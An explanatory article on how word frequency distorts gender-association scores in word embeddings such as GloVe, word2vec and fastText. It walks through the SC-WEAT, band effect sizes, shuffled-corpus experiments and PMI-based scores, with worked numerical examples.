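# Word frequency and gender associations in language models, and the risk of overcorrection in debiasing

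## What does it mean for a model to link a word with a gender?

A language model is a computer program that learns which words tend to occur together by processing large amounts of text. If *nurse* often appears near *she* and *carpenter* near *he* in that text, the model will represent *nurse* as more similar to *she*. An implicit gender association is a link like this that appears in a model's representations or choices even when nobody asks it about gender.

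These links vary with how often a word occurs, and the most frequent English words lean masculine. This complicates debiasing, which is any change to the data, model or prompt meant to reduce gender associations. A correction that ignores frequency may leave part of the association in place, or it may overcorrect and make a masculine association feminine instead of neutral.

These associations affect what models do in practice. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) mentions a résumé-screening program at Amazon that preferred men to women, and researchers have found similar stereotypes in online translation. A model writing a story has to give an unnamed surgeon a pronoun, and a learned association can influence which one it chooses.

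### Word frequency

Word frequency, which is how often a word occurs in a body of text, or corpus, is extremely uneven. According to Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. The law is only approximate. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* (Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral, 2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 texts, and one version fitted a little over 40% of them.

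In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) studied the 222,144 different words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which contains about 1.7 billion words. More than half of these, 116,340, occur no more than about 316 times, and only 117 occur more than a million times (leaving aside the gendered words that the study used for comparison). Most words in the vocabulary are therefore rare, even though a typical word on a page is very common. A statement about the gender of "words in general" can thus depend on whether each different word is counted once or every time it occurs.

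Publishers of ready-made word representations often leave out the word counts and list the vocabulary from most to least common. Many studies therefore use frequency rank, a word's place in that list, and report on the top 1,000 or 10,000 words.

### From text to vectors

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents a word. Three hundred numbers is a usual length. A single number in the list means little by itself; the information lies in how close one word's vector is to another's. Words that can stand in for each other get similar vectors, and they need not occur together for that to happen. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, give *immigrants* and *refugees* as an example. The same goes for gender: a word can acquire a feminine association without ever standing next to *she*, if it keeps the company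 of words that do. (Pointwise mutual information, a measure built on counts of words occurring together, picks up only the direct company.)

Several programs produce such vectors, and they differ in how they treat common words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes the skip-gram version of word2vec, which moves through a text word by word and adjusts each word's vector to better predict the words nearby. It also randomly discards many occurrences of very common words. At the typical setting, a word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences, while a word that appears once in every hundred thousand words loses none.

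GloVe counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in the whole corpus, then fits the vectors so that the product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of that count. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) explain the idea in *GloVe* with the words *ice* and *steam*. In their corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to occur near *ice* as near *steam*, *gas* is about twelve times as likely to occur near *steam* as near *ice*, and *fashion* is about equally likely to occur near either. The same kind of ratio, calculated for *she* and *he*, measures a word's association with gender.

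GloVe includes constants that can account for how common each word is, and it caps the weight of frequent word pairs so that they don't dominate the rest. Word frequency still affects the vectors. On the GloVe project page, Stanford NLP, the research group that distributes the program, notes that the vectors show long-range trends with word frequency that are "unlikely to have a linguistic origin", and that other methods share the problem.

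fastText builds a word's vector by adding up vectors for pieces of its spelling, three to six characters long, together with one for the whole word. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, show that this helps with rare words, which can borrow from commoner words that share their pieces. (The program marks where words begin and end, so the *her* inside *where* does not get mixed up with the pronoun.) A widely used set of fastText vectors comes from Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, who trained on Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages, and reversed the skip-gram task: the program predicts a word from its surroundings.

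word2vec, GloVe and fastText all give static embeddings, with one vector per word whatever the sentence. A static embedding has a single entry for *Will*, in which a man's name and the first word of "Will it rain?" are blended. The models behind today's chatbots use contextual embeddings, where the vector depends on the sentence, so the name and the verb come apart. That makes them harder to test, because a word on its own no longer has one vector to measure. One remedy, which *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes, is to put the words into template sentences. Static embeddings are still around all the same: Stanford NLP released new GloVe vectors in July 2025. They are also the easier place to see how the measurement works.

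### A test for people, adapted to words

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Length doesn't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1.

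The idea of using such similarities to detect stereotypes comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort words into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones; in another round, the pairing is switched. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of an association that the person may never have stated or noticed.

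Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity to create the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test measures whether one group of words, such as flowers, is closer to pleasant words than another group, such as insects. Using GloVe vectors, they reproduced every human result they tried. For flowers and insects, the effect size, a difference divided by the spread of the data, was 1.35 in people and 1.50 in the vectors. For the association of women's names with family and men's names with careers, it was 0.72 in people and 1.81 in the vectors.

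The "subjects" in WEAT are words, and Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan warn that its effect sizes are not directly comparable with those for people. The last pair of numbers therefore does not show that the vectors are two and a half times as prejudiced as people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

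To study frequency, researchers need a score for each word separately, not for groups. The 2017 paper supplied one, and it now goes by the name Single-Category Word Embedding Association Test (SC-WEAT). The word under study is the target word. The test compares it with two fixed lists of gendered reference words, which come from an online IAT study:

- feminine: *female, she, her, hers, woman, girl, daughter, sister*
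- masculine: *male, he, him, his, man, boy, son, brother*

The association score of a target word x is its average similarity to the feminine list minus its average similarity to the masculine list:

association score = mean cos(x, feminine words) − mean cos(x, masculine words)

A positive score means that the word leans feminine, a negative score that it leans masculine. SC-WEAT then divides this score by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities, which is a measure of how widely they are spread:

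effect size = association score / standard deviation of the similarities

Caliskan and colleagues (2022) follow the convention in psychology that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, and treat anything below 0.2 as null. Valentini and colleagues leave out the division and use the plain association score, so figures from the two studies are on different scales.

There is decent evidence that the score reflects real gender differences. For 50 occupations, the 2017 paper found a correlation of 0.90 between the effect size of the occupation's name and the percentage of women among its workers in the United States. For first names shared by women and men, the correlation between effect size and the percentage of women with the name was 0.84. But these words refer to people, for whom gender has a fairly plain meaning. It is less clear what a score would measure for *because*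 or *seven*, and the most common words in a corpus are mostly of this kind.

The score is also relative, so a word can score near zero because it is close to both lists or because it is far from both. The score treats gender as binary, which leaves out non-binary people. Caliskan and colleagues attribute this to limits in the data and the available methods. Every reference word counts equally, however rare it is. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, *she* occurs about 3.5 million times and *hers* 5,706 times, yet each contributes one eighth of the feminine average.

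### Direction and strength

The table gives a small example with invented similarities. It uses three reference words for each gender to keep the sums short, while a real test uses at least eight.

| Target word | *she* | *woman* | *daughter* | *he* | *man* | *son* | Association score | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *report* | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.0611 | −0.33 |
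| *necklace* | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.14 | 0.0746 | +1.88 |
| *gasket* | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.0129 | −1.55 |

For example, the feminine similarities of *report* average (0.24 + 0.18 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.18 and its masculine ones average (0.29 + 0.19 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.20, so its association score is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02. All six similarities average 0.19, and they differ from that average by 0.05, −0.01, −0.07, 0.10, 0 and −0.07. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0224, so the standard deviation is √(0.0224 / 6) ≈ 0.0611. The effect size is −0.02 / 0.0611, or about −0.33.

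So *report* is weakly masculine and *necklace* is strongly feminine. The sign of the score gives the direction of the association, and its absolute value gives the strength. Neither determines the other, so a masculine word can be weakly or strongly masculine.

*Gasket* and *report* have the same association score, −0.02, but *gasket* is more strongly masculine when measured by effect size. Its six similarities lie so close together that dividing by their spread turns a small gap into a large effect size. The two measures can therefore differ on the strength of an association, but they always agree on its direction, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign.

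The distinction matters even more for groups of words. In a vocabulary with 85 words like *report* and 15 like *necklace*, 85% of the words lean masculine. But the average association score is (85 × −0.02 + 15 × 0.14) / 100 = +0.004, which is very slightly feminine, because a few strong feminine associations outweigh many weak masculine ones. Counting directions and averaging scores therefore give opposite descriptions of the same vocabulary, and both are correct. A claim that frequent words are "more masculine" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean either that more of them lean masculine or that their masculine associations are stronger.

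## Are frequent words more strongly gendered, or only more often masculine?

Much of the evidence that frequent words lean masculine goes back to Caliskan and colleagues, who scored the most common words in two widely used sets of static embeddings. The GloVe set comes from 840 billion words of Common Crawl text as of 2014, and the fastText set from 600 billion words as of May 2017. Each lists about two million entries by frequency. Capitalized and lowercase forms, such as *Wedding* and *wedding*, are separate entries, and the lists also include numbers, abbreviations and scraps of other languages, such as *del* and *que*.

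They calculated the SC-WEAT effect size of each word in the top 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 entries, then counted how many leaned each way and how many passed the thresholds for a small, medium or large effect. The table gives the share of words that lean masculine at all and the number with at least a medium effect (0.5 or more in either direction), feminine plus masculine.

| Most frequent words | GloVe: masculine | GloVe: medium or large effect | fastText: masculine | fastText: medium or large effect |
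|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 1 + 15 = 16 (16%) | 83% | 1 + 8 = 9 (9%) |
| 1,000 | 77% | 37 + 178 = 215 (22%) | 65% | 73 + 137 = 210 (21%) |
| 10,000 | 65% | 1,229 + 2,686 = 3,915 (39%) | 58% | 1,399 + 2,139 = 3,538 (35%) |
| 100,000 | 55% | 20,671 + 27,272 = 47,943 (48%) | 57% | 20,516 + 28,563 = 49,079 (49%) |

As words get more frequent, their gender associations are more consistently masculine but weaker, as measured by the share of words with a medium or large association. A word picked at random from the 100,000 most frequent in GloVe is three times as likely to have such an association as one picked from the top 100. Caliskan and colleagues briefly note that lower-frequency words tend to have "higher bias", but their main result is about whether words lean masculine or feminine.

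The study's vivid stereotypes also come mostly from less frequent words. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent masculine and the 1,000 most frequent feminine GloVe words with an effect size of at least 0.5, and clustered each set into eleven groups. The masculine groups included sports, war, religion, engineering and big technology companies. The feminine groups included beauty, fashion, cooking and health, and two consisted of obscene or pornographic words. But only 178 masculine and 37 feminine words among the 1,000 most frequent words overall are that strongly gendered, so more than four fifths of the masculine set and nearly all of the feminine set must be less frequent words.

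### Separating the frequency bands

The four groups in the table are nested, so the top 1,000 includes the top 100, and so on. Subtracting each row from the next gives bands that don't overlap. For example, 199 (215 − 16) of the 900 GloVe words ranked 101 to 1,000, or 22%, have at least a medium effect.

| GloVe rank | Masculine | Masculine, medium or large | Feminine, medium or large | All medium or large | All large |
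|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 93% | 15% | 1% | 16% | 7% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 18% | 4% | 22% | 7% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 28% | 13% | 41% | 19% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 27% | 22% | 49% | 27% |

The nested figures don't show where the change comes from. Below rank 10,000, clearly masculine words are about as common as in the band above, at 27% against 28%, while clearly feminine ones rise from 13% to 22%. The vocabulary therefore becomes more balanced there almost entirely because it gains clearly feminine words. In the top 100, each word counts for a whole percentage point, so the step from 16% to 22% could easily be chance, but the step from 22% to 41% could not.

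In GloVe, frequent words have weaker gender associations even when only masculine words are counted, so the scarcity of feminine words in the frequent bands does not fully explain the drop. The share of masculine words with at least a medium effect is 16% in the top 100, then 24%, 44% and 51% in the next three bands. In fastText, the share for both genders together is 9%, 22%, 37% and 51%.

The choice of threshold does matter, though. If a small effect (0.2) is enough, the GloVe figures are nearly flat: 77%, 69%, 74% and 78% of the words in the four bands pass. What is special about the top 100 is that 60 of them are masculine with an effect between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with 16% of the words in the last band. The most frequent GloVe words are usually gendered, then, but mildly, and nearly all in the same direction. (In fastText the share that passes 0.2 rises from 48% in the top 100 to 79%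 in the last band, so there the fall in strength shows at every threshold.)

The direction of gender associations is easily mistaken for their strength. Caliskan and colleagues call fastText less biased than GloVe and suggest that the representation of women online improved between 2014 and 2017. That fits the direction of the frequent words, but over the whole 100,000, fastText has more masculine words than GloVe (56,603 against 54,967) and more large effects (27,576 against 25,742). The two sets of embeddings also come from different programs as well as different text, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of time. Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo make a similar mistake with newer embeddings in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*. In one model the masculine share falls from 86% of the top 100 words to 54% of the top 100,000, and they conclude from such falls that models "become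 less biased with a broader selection of frequently used words". A share near 50% means only that the two directions balance, and every word could still be strongly gendered.

### Large effects for frequent words

Valentini and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They scored two other sets of pretrained word vectors, GloVe trained on Wikipedia and news text and word2vec trained on Google News. In GloVe, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words lean masculine "with large effect sizes", and rarer words lean feminine with medium to large effect sizes. In word2vec, the 100 most frequent words shift sharply towards masculine, and less frequent words lean slightly feminine.

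But "effect size" means something different here. Caliskan and colleagues divide one word's association score by the spread of that word's sixteen similarities. Valentini and colleagues average the association scores of all the words in a frequency band and divide by how much the words differ from one another:

band effect size = average score in the band / standard deviation of the scores in the band

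If half the words in a band score −0.01 and the other half −0.03, the average is −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01. The band effect size is then −2, which is very large, although every score is close to zero. If half the words score −0.30 and the other half +0.26, the average is again −0.02, but the standard deviation is 0.28 and the band effect size is only −0.07. The band effect size can therefore be large because the scores vary little, even if no word is strongly associated with either gender.

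The GloVe counts of Caliskan and colleagues show the same pattern when treated in the same way. The counts give only a range of effect sizes for each word, so the table below uses the midpoint of that range (0.1, 0.35 or 0.65) as an assumed value, and 1.0 for every large effect.

| GloVe rank | Average effect size | Average ignoring the sign | Standard deviation between words | Band effect size |
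|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | −0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | −1.2 |
| 101–1,000 | −0.21 | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.55 |
| 1,001–10,000 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.28 |
| 10,001–100,000 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.08 |

These estimates are rough, but the assumption about large effects makes little difference, since setting them to 1.2 changes the −1.2 in the first row to −1.1. So the most frequent words have a large effect size as a band, but weaker associations per word than the rarest band. The two studies agree on frequent words.

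The two studies differ on rare words. In the GloVe vectors that Valentini and colleagues used, rare words lean feminine on average, whereas Caliskan and colleagues still find a slight masculine majority between ranks 10,001 and 100,000. The vectors come from different text, but it is hard to say whether that explains the difference.

### How far to trust the strength of rare words

Models have less data on rare words, so some of these words' high scores may be noise. SC-WEAT is rather vulnerable to this because it uses only sixteen reference words. If a word's sixteen similarities were independent draws from a normal distribution, it would still have roughly a one in three chance of reaching an effect size of 0.5 and a one in eight chance of reaching 0.8. In the rarest GloVe band, 49% of words reach 0.5 and 27% reach 0.8, so this kind of chance doesn't fully explain the high scores. Still,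 a medium effect for a single word is weak evidence of a gender association.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested one source of noise, the random numbers from which training starts. They trained each model 32 times with different starting points and checked whether every word kept its gender score. More frequent words had more consistent scores. With word2vec vectors from Wikipedia articles, about 0.1% of the full vocabulary had poor consistency, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words. Both percentages are too small for random starting points to explain why half the rare words and a sixth of the most common ones have at least a medium effect.

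However, all 32 versions were trained on the same text. A word that occurs a few hundred times gets its vector from those few hundred sentences, and another sample of the web would have contained different ones. Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rarest GloVe words were the most sensitive to changes in the training data. Noise from the choice of training text could be much larger, and Du and colleagues' test would not detect it.

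High frequency may also distort a word's effect size. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, found that frequent words are more similar to each other than to rare words. A frequent target word may therefore be close to *he* and *she* and far from *hers*, whatever it means. This would spread out its sixteen similarities and shrink the effect size, as with the invented word *report* in the previous section.

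Caliskan and colleagues did not publish the undivided scores, which would show how much of the fall in strength comes from the division. But *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the undivided score is not "magnitude-comparable", so a higher score does not necessarily mean a stronger association. Strength *as SC-WEAT measures it* falls with frequency. It is less certain that the underlying associations are weaker, but nothing in these counts suggests that they are stronger.

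### What "stronger" can mean

A larger share of frequent words lean masculine, and the average word in a frequent band leans further masculine, at about −0.33 in the GloVe top 100 compared with −0.05 in the last band. It is therefore correct to say that frequent words have "a stronger masculine bias" if this refers to the average. But the GloVe and fastText counts contradict the claim that a typical frequent word has a stronger link to men than a typical rare word with a masculine lean.

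"Stronger" might also mean that the gender scores of frequent words match stereotypes about women and men more closely. Caliskan and colleagues provide a partial test. They compared gender scores with human ratings of nearly 20,000 words for dominance, or how strongly a word suggests control. In GloVe, the correlation between feminine association and dominance is −0.16 for the 1,000 most frequent words, −0.21 for the top 10,000 and −0.20 for the full set. Words that suggest control therefore lean masculine, but the link is no closer among frequent words. The correlation for the top 100 is +0.05, but that is too few words to say much. The corresponding fastText figures are −0.10, −0.08 and −0.07, so the link is slightly closer among frequent words, though weak throughout.

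Newer evidence on a different pattern is consistent with the GloVe result. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) measured gender associations in twelve models and found that abstract words have more masculine associations than concrete ones. For single words, the average correlation between masculine association and concreteness is −0.085, and controlling for word frequency leaves it almost unchanged at −0.091. The correlation is also negative within each fifth of the vocabulary when words are ranked by frequency, so this pattern does not depend on the most common words.

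The last meaning concerns influence. Caliskan and colleagues argue that the most frequent words have the greatest effect on what language models produce, so that a gender linked with frequent words will be overrepresented in the output. Part of this is simple arithmetic. By Zipf's law, the top 100 words account for this share of all occurrences of the top 100,000:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000) = 5.19 / 12.09 ≈ 43%

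Each of the other three bands accounts for about 19%. Weighting the GloVe bands by these shares gives the masculine proportion of the words on an ordinary page:

0.43 × 93% + 0.19 × 76% + 0.19 × 64% + 0.19 × 54% ≈ 77%

The same sum for medium and large effects gives about 28%. A word picked at random from a list of the 100,000 most frequent words therefore has a 55% chance of leaning masculine and a 48% chance of being at least moderately gendered. For a word picked at random from a page of text, the chances are about 77% and 28%. These figures are rough, but weighting by use clearly makes the masculine lean more common and the typical association weaker.

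Caliskan and colleagues measured word vectors and did not test any application, so their results don't show whether the masculine lean of frequent words affects what a model writes. A slight masculine lean in *of* might add up over millions of sentences, or it might have no effect, because a model choosing a pronoun for a surgeon has much better clues. The argument that the lean influences a model's writing is plausible but needs evidence from model output.

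### The masculine default as a hypothesis

Caliskan and colleagues interpret the masculine majority among frequent words as direct evidence that everyday language in the English-speaking world has a masculine default, a tendency to treat men as the standard case of a person. They take the idea from Sapna Cheryan and Hazel Rose Markus and support it with psychology experiments. People judge a name to be more famous if they have seen it before, and they like things more after encountering them repeatedly. By the same logic, a group that appears more often in text could come to seem like the normal case.

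The hypothesis also predicts that feminine words should include more adjectives, because writers should feel more need to describe women if women are the exception. In GloVe, 857 of the 10,000 most frequent feminine words are adjectives, compared with 495 of the masculine ones. In fastText the gap is much smaller, 570 to 524.

Men appear more often than women in the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini and colleagues, where *he* occurs more than three times as often as *she*. But this does not explain why words like *of* or *seven* should be closer to *he*. They might be closer because of what people write about men, as a masculine default requires, or only because *of*, *seven* and *he* are all very common. The second possibility is serious, since Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words still lean masculine in a shuffled corpus, where the sentences no longer describe anyone.

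## How much of the pattern comes from the measure and not from the text?

When the words of a text are randomly shuffled, *nurse* is no more associated with *she* than *carpenter* is, so a good measure of gender association should score both near zero. Frequent words still lean masculine in the shuffled corpus of Valentini and colleagues, so at least part of that lean cannot come from what people write about women and men.

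### The shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues first saw the pattern in ready-made GloVe and word2vec vectors. To be able to change the text, they then trained GloVe and skip-gram vectors themselves on the 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia, with the default settings that social scientists typically use. The pattern held. With GloVe, words leaned further masculine the more frequent they were. With skip-gram, frequent words leaned masculine with medium to large effect sizes. (These are again effect sizes for whole frequency bands, not for single words.)

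This does not show what causes the pattern, because frequent words might really be associated more with masculine words in the text, directly or indirectly. Valentini and colleagues therefore made five shuffled copies of the corpus, keeping each word's frequency but randomizing where it occurs. They trained new vectors on each copy and averaged each word's five scores.

In the shuffled text, the masculine lean still grew with word frequency for both GloVe and skip-gram. The effect sizes were large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more, which make up about 11,800 words, or 5% of the vocabulary. Rare words leaned feminine with GloVe and slightly masculine with skip-gram. Meaning cannot explain any of these results because, apart from chance patterns, shuffling preserves only how often each word occurs.

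### Unequal reference words

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance between the two lists of reference words. These are the counts in their Wikipedia corpus:

| Feminine word | Occurrences | Masculine word | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | 3,517,570 | *he* | 11,815,189 |
| *her* | 3,720,408 | *him* | 1,811,552 |
| *hers* | 5,706 | *his* | 9,603,118 |
| *daughter* | 294,043 | *son* | 541,828 |
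| *woman* | 236,954 | *man* | 443,881 |
| *sister* | 179,511 | *brother* | 287,544 |
| *female* | 282,159 | *male* | 181,471 |
| *girl* | 141,616 | *boy* | 124,326 |

The masculine words occur 24.8 million times and the feminine ones 8.4 million times. But the association score gives every reference word equal weight, so the frequency of a typical word on each list matters more than the totals. The geometric mean of the counts is about 870,000 for the masculine list and 280,000 for the feminine one, a ratio of 3.1. Much of this gap is due to *hers*. Without it, the feminine mean rises to about 490,000 and the ratio falls to 1.8.

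Men appear more often than women in Wikipedia. This is itself a bias, and anyone can measure it by counting. The association score is meant to measure whether a word is used differently with women than with men. If the score also reflects the difference in counts, it mixes the two.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that the measure can give a gender score to a word that is neutral in the text. In skip-gram, frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2, and its dot product with both *she* and *he* is 2. If *she* has length 4 and the more frequent *he* has length 5, the similarities are 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.20. Subtracting the second from the first gives the neutral word a score of +0.05. The paper shows that, for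 skip-gram vectors that reproduce the counts in the text perfectly, a neutral word scores zero only if the two reference words are equally frequent.

This proof explains why a neutral word can get a score other than zero, but not why frequent words should lean masculine. In the example, the word leans feminine, towards the rarer pronoun, and it would lean masculine only if the products were −2 instead of 2. The length of the target word's vector divides both similarities equally, so it can change the size of the score but not its sign. The link between the target word's frequency and the direction of its score must therefore have another cause.

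### How frequency gets into the vectors

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues looked for that link in a second study. They sorted the Wikipedia vocabulary into frequency bands, drew 500 random word pairs for every combination of bands, and averaged the cosine similarity of each set. They plotted the averages as heat maps, where the color of each cell shows the average similarity for two bands. If the vectors reflected only meaning, random pairs from a shuffled corpus would be equally similar on average, and each heat map would be a single color.

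With GloVe, skip-gram and fastText, frequent words were more similar to each other than other pairs of words were, in both the real and the shuffled text. In the shuffled text, this began at around 10,000 occurrences, which is also where the masculine scores became large. With GloVe on the real text, words of about the same frequency were also moderately to highly similar, whatever that frequency was, while words that occur a million times had little similarity to words that occur a hundred times.

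*Of* and *he* are both extremely common, and that alone makes their vectors similar. *Of* is also similar to *she*, but less so to *daughter* and least of all to *hers*. The masculine list has more of the very common words, so *of* is closer to it on average than to the feminine list. With GloVe, a rare word is closer to the feminine list, whose words are rarer, and so it comes out as feminine.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The top two directions closely followed word frequency, and did so more strongly in the shuffled text. Some debiasing methods begin by removing such directions. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) reports a similar result from a different way of splitting skip-gram vectors into components, in which one component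 tracks frequency better than it tracks any particular meaning.

With skip-gram, the effect develops visibly during training. Every vector starts at a random position, and the program moves it a little each time the word occurs. After one pass through the shuffled text, the vectors of rare words have probably hardly moved, and they are still fairly similar to one another. The vectors of frequent words have moved far, and all in much the same way, because the words' neighbors are a random sample of the whole vocabulary. Frequency matters more with each further pass, and by the last one it accounts for more of the variation between vectors than anything else.

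GloVe gets there by another route. In a shuffled text, the expected number of times that words a and b occur close together depends only on how common each of them is:

log(expected count of a and b) = log(frequency of a) + log(frequency of b) + constant

GloVe's constants could absorb these terms, but the vectors still seem to encode frequency. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) trained both programs on 500 million words of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies of that text. By one measure, the GloVe vectors trained on shuffled text effectively used only about 11 of their 300 dimensions, which suggests that they lie along a curve from rare words to common ones. The skip-gram vectors trained on shuffled text used 256 dimensions, but many of them had the same few words as neighbors, and those words lay close to a direction that all the vectors share. Quigley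 did not measure gender associations, but this contrast may help explain why the two programs treat rare words differently.

Changing the settings does not remove the problem. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tried 78 combinations of settings across the three programs, varying, for example, how many neighboring words count as context. Similarity depended on frequency in all of them. It also did when they measured similarity by the distance between vectors instead of the angle.

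### Deleting *he*

If the imbalance between reference words affects gender scores, changing the imbalance should change the scores. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tested this with a single reference word for each gender, *she* and *he*. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred about a million times, then 100,000 times, then 10,000 times. The count of *she* fell only from about 3.5 million to 3.3 million. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences described men in the same way as before, only less often. The researchers then scored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated how feminine or masculine each word seems.

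| Program | Words affected | Effect of making *he* rarer |
|---|---|---|
| skip-gram | frequent words only | they move towards feminine |
| fastText | all words | they move towards feminine, until every word has a feminine score |
| GloVe | frequent and rare words | frequent words move towards feminine, rare words towards masculine |

With fastText, the main change is in the average lean of all words. In the last corpus everything comes out feminine, which a researcher who looked up only one word could easily miss. With GloVe, the order of words from most masculine to most feminine also changes. When *he* is rare enough, *war*, *battle*, *new* and *art* come out more feminine than *hostess*. *Lioness*, a rare word, can come out more masculine than *wrestler*. Even words that are gendered by definition, such as *daughter* and *grandpa*, move in this way.

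The more extreme versions of this corpus are quite artificial. In the last one, *she* is more than 300 times as common as *he*, a ratio far beyond that of any ordinary collection of English text. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the score is sensitive to frequency than of how wrong the score is in normal use. When the researchers deleted *she* instead, GloVe and skip-gram gave the expected results but fastText did not, and the researchers had no explanation for the difference.

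The same problem affects comparisons other than gender. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues got much the same result when they compared words with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found that the problem can also produce a convincing but false result with ordinary text. They measured the association between Black names and unpleasant words in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. Areas with higher scores also showed more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test. The correlation was 0.23, and it fell only to 0.22 after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. Controlling for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones reduced it to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. The vectors placed rare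 words closer to unpleasant ones, so the tweet scores mostly reflected how rarely people in each area mentioned Black names.

### A score based on counts

One way around the problem is to skip the vectors and work from counts. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur close together with how often they would do so by chance. For a target word x and the feminine reference words F, it is

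PMI(x, F) = log [ P(x, F) / (P(x) × P(F)) ]

P(x, F) is the probability that x and any of the feminine words occur within a few words of each other, and P(x) and P(F) are the probabilities of each occurring at all. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, made this into a gender score by subtracting the same quantity for the masculine words M. Dividing P(x, F) by P(F) gives P(x | F), the probability of finding x at a place near a feminine word. The score is therefore

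PMI(x, F) − PMI(x, M) = log [ P(x | F) / P(x) ] − log [ P(x | M) / P(x) ] = log [ P(x | F) / P(x | M) ]

The target word's own frequency, P(x), appears in both terms and cancels out. The imbalance between *he* and *she* also cancels out, because each probability is a share of the places near one gender's words. The invented example below has 1,000 places near feminine words and 3,000 near masculine ones.

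| Target word | Near feminine words | Near masculine words | Ratio of shares | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *harbor* | 4 (0.4%) | 24 (0.8%) | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.75 to 0.37 |
| *city* | 40 (4%) | 240 (8%) | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.03 to −0.36 |
| *seven* | 10 (1%) | 30 (1%) | 1 | 0 | −0.72 to 0.72 |

*City* is ten times as common as *harbor* but gets the same score. *Seven* occurs three times as often near masculine words as near feminine ones, but it scores zero because there are three times as many positions near masculine words. The score is also easy to interpret. In the Wikipedia corpus of Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, *nurse* scores 1.32, which means it is e^1.32 ≈ 3.7 times as likely to occur near a feminine reference word as near a masculine one.

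The last column of the table shows the drawback for rare words. The standard error of the score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is roughly

standard error = √(1 / count near feminine words + 1 / count near masculine words)

The standard error is 0.54 for *harbor* and 0.17 for *city*. The data therefore show that *city* leans masculine, but *harbor* could just as well be neutral or slightly feminine. Embeddings of rare words are also noisy, but the noise is harder to see because a vector does not come with a standard error.

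When Valentini and colleagues applied PMI to the real Wikipedia, every frequency band skewed slightly masculine, and the scores varied more among rare words. The skew remained in the shuffled copies, again regardless of frequency, even though the shuffled text contains no gender differences.

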